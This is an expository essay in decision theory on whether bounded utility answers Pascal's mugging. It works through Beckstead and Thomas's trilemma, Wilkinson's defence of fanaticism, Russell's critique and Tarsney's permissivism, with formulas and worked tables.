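Thresholds change how Pascal treats small probabilities. He could leave the probabilities alone and limit the payoffs instead. Suppose he counts every possible outcome, but no outcome is worth more than $C$ utils to him or less than $-C$. Then

$$\left|\sum_{o} P(o)\,U(o)\right| \;\le\; \sum_{o} P(o)\,|U(o)| \;\le\; C \sum_{o} P(o) = C.$$

The proof assumes nothing about the probabilities except that they add up to 1. It therefore works for any prior, including the universal prior, which is why de Blanc could offer bounded utility as a way out of his own theorem. Pascal's utility must be bounded below as well as above. Without a lower bound, a simulator who played a St. Petersburg game and subtracted the prize from our utility would make every expected utility minus infinity.

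One simple bounded function values $n$ happy days at

$$U(n) = \frac{n}{1 + n/C}.$$

If $C$ is a million, a thousand happy days are worth 999 utils, a million are worth 500,000, and 3^^^3 are worth just under a million. A St. Petersburg game that pays $2^k$ happy days is then worth about 19 utils. Menger's method of choosing better prizes fails at the twentieth toss, because no outcome is worth $2^{20}$ utils.

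### How low the ceiling must be

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion and the wallet is worth 1 util. If the most he can gain is $G$ utils, no offer is worth more than $10^{-16} \times G$ in expectation. So he is sure to refuse every offer only if $G$ is less than $10^{16}$ times what the wallet is worth. With $C$ at $10^{16}$ in the formula above, the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days are worth 0.99 utils in expectation, slightly less than the wallet, so Pascal keeps it.

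A high ceiling keeps every expected utility finite, but it doesn't protect Pascal from this mugger. If $C$ is $10^{30}$, the mugger can still make an offer worth nearly $10^{14}$ wallets. Even the lower ceiling protects Pascal only if the mugger asks for the whole wallet. If the mugger asks for a single livre, worth perhaps a tenth of a util, the ceiling has to be below $10^{15}$ to protect Pascal.

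A limit of $10^{16}$ happy days is generous for one man, since it amounts to 27 trillion years, but much less so for someone who cares about everybody. Eight billion people with 20,000 happy days each have $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ between them, so about 60 such generations would reach the limit.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, then 1,000 years with probability $0.999^3$, and so on. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and she dies that night.

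The last column of the table shows what each ticket is worth to someone who uses the bounded function above, with years in place of days and $C$ set to a million.

| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability | Expected happy years | Expected utility with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| 9 | $10^9$ | 0.991 | about $9.9 \times 10^8$ | 990,046 |
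| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 0.990 | about $9.9 \times 10^9$ | 989,946 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | about $10^{49{,}978}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Someone who maximizes expected happy years makes every trade. The woman whose utility has a ceiling stops after nine, when she has a 99.1 percent chance of a billion years. That seems a sensible place to stop, but no prize, however large, would persuade her to give up another tenth of a percent of that chance.

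Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank gambles has at least one of these features:

- It is reckless, their word for fanatical: a large enough prize outweighs any sure payoff, however small the chance of winning it.
- It is timid. However strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff for which no larger payoff would make up for a slight decrease.
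- It is non-transitive. One gamble is better than another, which is better than a third, but the first isn't better than the third.

The proof generalizes the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, then for any gamble there is a better one with a slightly lower probability and a larger prize. Repeating this trade finitely many times can bring the probability down to any positive value. If each trade cuts the probability by 0.1 percent, it takes about 36,800 trades to reach the credence Pascal gave the mugger. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff at the start.

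For an expected utility maximizer, being timid is the same as having an upper limit on utility. So anyone who bounds utility to escape the mugger has to refuse one of the devil's trades.

### What timid theories imply

Refusing a trade looks reasonable when the payoff is already enormous, so Beckstead and Thomas give an example with a modest payoff. A machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory might hold that a 9.9 percent chance of saving any larger number is no better. The machine is then changed in steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives it saves with probability 9.9 percent by ten, and reduces the number it saves with the remaining 0.1 percent probability by one. After the first step, it has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1 percent chance of saving 999. Each step looks like an obvious improvement, but after 1,000 of them the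 machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving $10^{1{,}003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Since the timid theory holds that this is no better than the original machine, it has to say that at least one step was not an improvement.

Bounded utility also leads to extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion happy years bring someone extremely close to her maximum utility, and she can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She may have to choose the first, giving up a 50 percent chance of nearly $10^{80}$ more happy years to avoid a 50 percent chance of one more second of misery.

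A ceiling on utility doesn't even rule out betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that life has always been wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens must choose between modestly benefiting everyone alive if the histories are true and benefiting just a few people if they are false. If the histories are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost no utility, so the citizens may have to bet on the conspiracy.

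They also think a lower limit on utility is especially hard to believe in. Another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because there has already been a great deal of it. Yet an upper limit alone protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger but not from Yudkowsky's, who threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people.

Recklessness has its own problems. It violates the kind of dominance principle that Christiano used in his impossibility results, and it leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of some large finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. Anyone who accepts the mugger's reasoning about finite rewards is therefore close to accepting Pascal's wager too.

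### Lives in distant galaxies

The closer an agent's utility already is to its upper bound, the less she can gain. If she cares about everyone, how close it is depends partly on people she can't affect.

Suppose Pascal applies the bounded function, with $C$ at $10^{16}$, to the total number of happy days that anyone ever has. If there have been hardly any, he refuses the mugger, as before. But if he learns that people in distant galaxies have already had $99 \times 10^{16}$ happy days, the total is worth 99 percent of the ceiling. One more happy day, which is what the wallet is worth, then adds only 0.0001 utils. The mugger can still offer nearly $10^{14}$ utils, which at Pascal's credence is worth 0.01 utils, or a hundred wallets. Pascal should now pay, although only his knowledge of people in distant galaxies has changed.

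Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a problem of this kind if distant lives count as much as nearby ones. In their example, $n$ happy people may or may not live in another galaxy, and we can choose between two projects here that don't affect them.

| | Galaxy inhabited (probability $p$) | Galaxy empty (probability $q$) | Galaxy empty (remaining probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $n$ people | 0 | 0 |
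| Small project | $n$ people | $n$ people | 0 |
| Large project | $n + N$ people | 0 | 0 |

The small project creates $n$ people with probability $q$. The large one creates $N$ people with probability $p$, where $N$ is a trillion times $n$ and $p$ is a trillion times $q$, so it looks far better. But if we count the people in the other galaxy, the small project gives a probability of $p + q$ that there are $n$ people, and the large project gives a very slightly lower probability that there are far more. In at least one case like this, a timid theory implies that the large project is no better.

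### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that these drawbacks are too serious. It opens with Dyson's wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Someone has 2,000 dollars to give away. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research will one day allow infinitely many blissful lives and will succeed only with her gift. Even if the chance is 1 in $10^{100}$, expected value theory favors the research. Wilkinson argues that a large enough finite number of lives would justify the same choice.

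Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger with reflection. This seems a fair answer, because the studies show that people are careless with small probabilities, whereas Pascal doesn't want to pay even after doing the multiplication correctly.

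Wilkinson's positive case doesn't assume expected value theory. Besides the chain of trades, it relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply all the payoffs of both by the same number. With $C$ at a million, our bounded function violates this principle. It ranks a 50 percent chance of 1,000 happy days above 400 happy days for certain, but 400 million days for certain above a 50 percent chance of a billion. Theories that reject fanaticism but keep Scale Independence, such as some threshold rules, must instead let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in the size of the payoff.

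### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's next principle, Background Independence, requires that adding the same amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking of two gambles. Someone who violates it might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities today. Pascal violates it by letting the value in distant galaxies affect his choice.

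Ancient Egypt would rarely matter. If its people had a trillion happy days between them, the most that the mugger can offer, measured in wallets, would rise by one part in 10,000 under our bounded function, enough to change only a very close decision. But the same principle is at stake, and the rest of the universe may contain many more happy days than Egypt did.

Even someone who accepts Background Independence may face a similar problem. Suppose Pascal would refuse the mugger if he knew how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley, whatever the amount, but he is extremely uncertain about it. If his uncertainty follows a wide enough Cauchy distribution, paying stochastically dominates refusing, so he should pay. Yet he already knows that if he spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned the exact amount, he would refuse. Wilkinson finds this even more irrational than letting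 the decision depend on ancient Egypt, and concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism.

Someone with bounded utility doesn't have this problem. If she would refuse whatever she discovered, her expected utility is higher if she refuses now. She usually gives up Background Independence, but there are some good reasons for doing so.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) describes a case where distant strangers do seem to matter. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and we can build one of two spacecraft to carry a few survivors to another star. The first will work only if a certain physical theory is true, in which case the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. The second will work only if a rival, equally likely theory is true, in which case we are probably alone. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the second,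 because that makes it much more likely that intelligent life will survive somewhere. Many people will agree, although the other civilizations are far beyond our reach.

### Russell's assessment

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the argument from distant galaxies nor the one from the Indus Valley persuasive. The general principles that make these arguments attractive also conflict with fanaticism.

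The argument from distant galaxies uses Separability, the principle that we can ignore whatever is the same under both options, even if we are uncertain about it. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery $W$ creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, with the St. Petersburg probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries $X$ and $Y$ each create one life fewer at the same odds, so $W$ is better than either. Separability then implies that running $W$ both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running $X$ here and $Y$ there.

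But an extra coin can link $X$ and $Y$ without changing either lottery's odds, much as it linked two of the tickets in the example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Together, $X$ and $Y$ then always create exactly twice as many lives as $W$, as do two copies of $W$. So the two copies of $W$ would have to be better than themselves.

A version of Separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone would believe the restricted version except as part of the general one. If what happens in a distant galaxy is irrelevant, it should also be irrelevant in lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

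The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that one option can't be better than another now if we know it wouldn't be better whatever we went on to learn. Fanatics violate this principle themselves. A fanatic considers a new St. Petersburg ticket with slightly larger prizes better than her old one, but once she learns what the new ticket pays, she will no longer consider it better, whatever the amount.

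Russell shows that Background Independence, by contrast, can be combined with an upper limit on utility. If $n$ happy lives are worth $-2^{-n}$ utils, utility approaches zero as $n$ grows but never reaches it. Adding $k$ lives to every outcome divides every utility by $2^k$, so the ranking of gambles stays the same.

For unhappy lives, $n$ is negative, and the same formula makes 60 of them worth about $-10^{18}$ utils. Any number of happy lives would add at most 1 util to an empty world, so a 1 in 10 quadrillion risk of 60 unhappy lives would outweigh them. A gentler curve would still have no lower limit, so a mugger who makes threats would still win. Russell proves that, given several other plausible principles, Background Independence always leads to fanaticism about gains or about losses.

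Someone who wants limits in both directions therefore has to give something up. She can apply a bounded function to the total value of the universe, and let distant lives affect her choices as Pascal did. Or she can put separate ceilings on nearby and distant value and add the results. This preserves separability, but once the value in a distant galaxy is near its ceiling, no number of extra happy people there can make up for a large loss here. Moving people between galaxies could even change how good the universe is.

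Russell doesn't know which view is true and thinks all the consistent ones are strange. Still, the assessment weakens Wilkinson's case considerably, because fanaticism seemed necessary for keeping some simple, general principles, and a fanatic can't keep them either.

### Whether values are open to revision

A person who thinks every life matters equally may object that none of this is a reason to change her mind. She cares as much about the billionth person rescued as about the first, and a mathematical problem with infinite sums doesn't change that. In her view, adopting a bound on utility because it makes the sums converge is as bad as adopting a prior because it lets her avoid paying the mugger.

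A bounded utility function needn't describe how good outcomes are. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish the value of an outcome from its utility, which also reflects attitudes to risk. Someone with a bounded utility function can hold that saving two billion people is exactly twice as good as saving one billion, and always prefer to save more, while her utility levels off because she is very cautious with gambles over such numbers. Her caution doesn't affect how she ranks outcomes that are certain, but it does change how she gambles with lives, and she may regard her willingness to take a fair bet to save more people as one of her values too.

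A stronger reply is that if nobody can state a set of preferences consistently, nobody had those preferences to revise. Christiano's impossibility results show that unbounded utility is inconsistent with some natural rules for infinite lotteries. Russell also cites a result by the economist Luc Lauwers that, if utility is unbounded, no one can write down a complete ranking of all gambles that agrees with expected utility theory in ordinary cases and obeys a standard independence axiom. Proofs that such rankings exist rely on the axiom of choice, which gives no way to construct one. Someone who says she simply maximizes expected lives saved has therefore not described a complete set of preferences.

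This reply is correct about infinite lotteries, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is the right revision. Her preferences among lotteries with finitely many outcomes are consistent, and Goodsell's theory extends them to infinite lotteries by giving up infinite dominance instead. She has to give up something, but it needn't be her view that every life counts the same. The reply also doesn't help Pascal, because his bet with the mugger has only two outcomes.

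### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney's book is about "extreme tradeoffs", in which an agent can either make things somewhat better for certain or very slightly raise the chance that a vastly better outcome replaces a disastrous or mediocre one. It defends permissivism, a position between fanaticism and its opposite, which holds that rationality allows a range of attitudes to such choices and rules out only the most extreme attitudes.

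The case against fanaticism uses three St. Petersburg games. Their prizes, in utils, could be these:

| Game | First heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better blue game | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Worse blue game | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Green game | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The same blue coin decides both blue games, and a separate green coin decides the green one. The agent must choose a blue game. If she chooses the better one, she will learn her prize and can then exchange it for the green game. A fanatic prefers the green game to any finite prize, so she knows she would make the exchange. She chooses the worse blue game to avoid ending up with the green one. However the blue coin lands, she gets half of what she could have had by choosing the better game and keeping her prize.

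The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory, since someone can construct such games for any fanatical ranking. A fanatic could commit herself in advance to keeping her prize, but Tarsney doubts that a past decision can bind someone who now rationally prefers to switch. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that no set of rational preferences can guard against every trap of this kind when there are infinitely many outcomes.

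Full anti-fanaticism has problems even without infinite games. Someone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one should also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in a chance she already has. Tarsney therefore considers the view that some sure improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability, however large the stakes.

Suppose an agent always values a certain extra year of happy life more than a change of 1 in 1,000 in the probability of any outcome. She expects to live 1,000 more years, whichever of 1,000 equally likely lottery tickets wins. Someone offers her an extra year whichever ticket wins, in return for losing 1,000 years if ticket 1 wins. She accepts, then accepts the same offer for ticket 2, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Whichever ticket wins, she has now gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so she is back where she started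 after 1,000 exchanges that she considered improvements. A lower threshold only makes the cycle longer. At 1 in a trillion, it would take a trillion exchanges, which would make her hard to exploit but no more consistent. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* gives the argument in more detail.

Bounded utility avoids the cycle because it isn't fully anti-fanatical. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 99 percent chance of a future so good that it almost reaches her ceiling. An extra benefit today counts for almost nothing in those 99 percent of cases, so its expected value is only about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. This makes a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction about a hundred times easier to justify. The ceiling still limits what she will give up for that reduction, but less tightly than it seems to.

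Tarsney concludes that a rational agent may maximize the expectation of any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes more utility. The bound can be so low that she almost never takes a long shot, or so high that she acts like a fanatic in every choice she will ever face. She may also leave some of her preferences open. Before the blue coin lands, she must not plan to exchange every possible prize for the green game, but she needn't decide which prizes she would keep.

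In practice, Tarsney thinks, an agent who cares about everyone has less freedom than this, because she is very uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains. Under plausible assumptions, stochastic dominance requires her to take a long shot at a large enough reward if its probability exceeds the sure benefit she would give up divided by the spread of that uncertainty. If the spread of Pascal's uncertainty is ten billion lives of 20,000 happy days each, or 200 trillion happy days, he must give up one happy day for a vast reward only if the chance of getting it is better than about 1 in 200 trillion. His credence in the mugger is 50 times lower, so he may keep his wallet, though Tarsney's view also permits him to hand it over.
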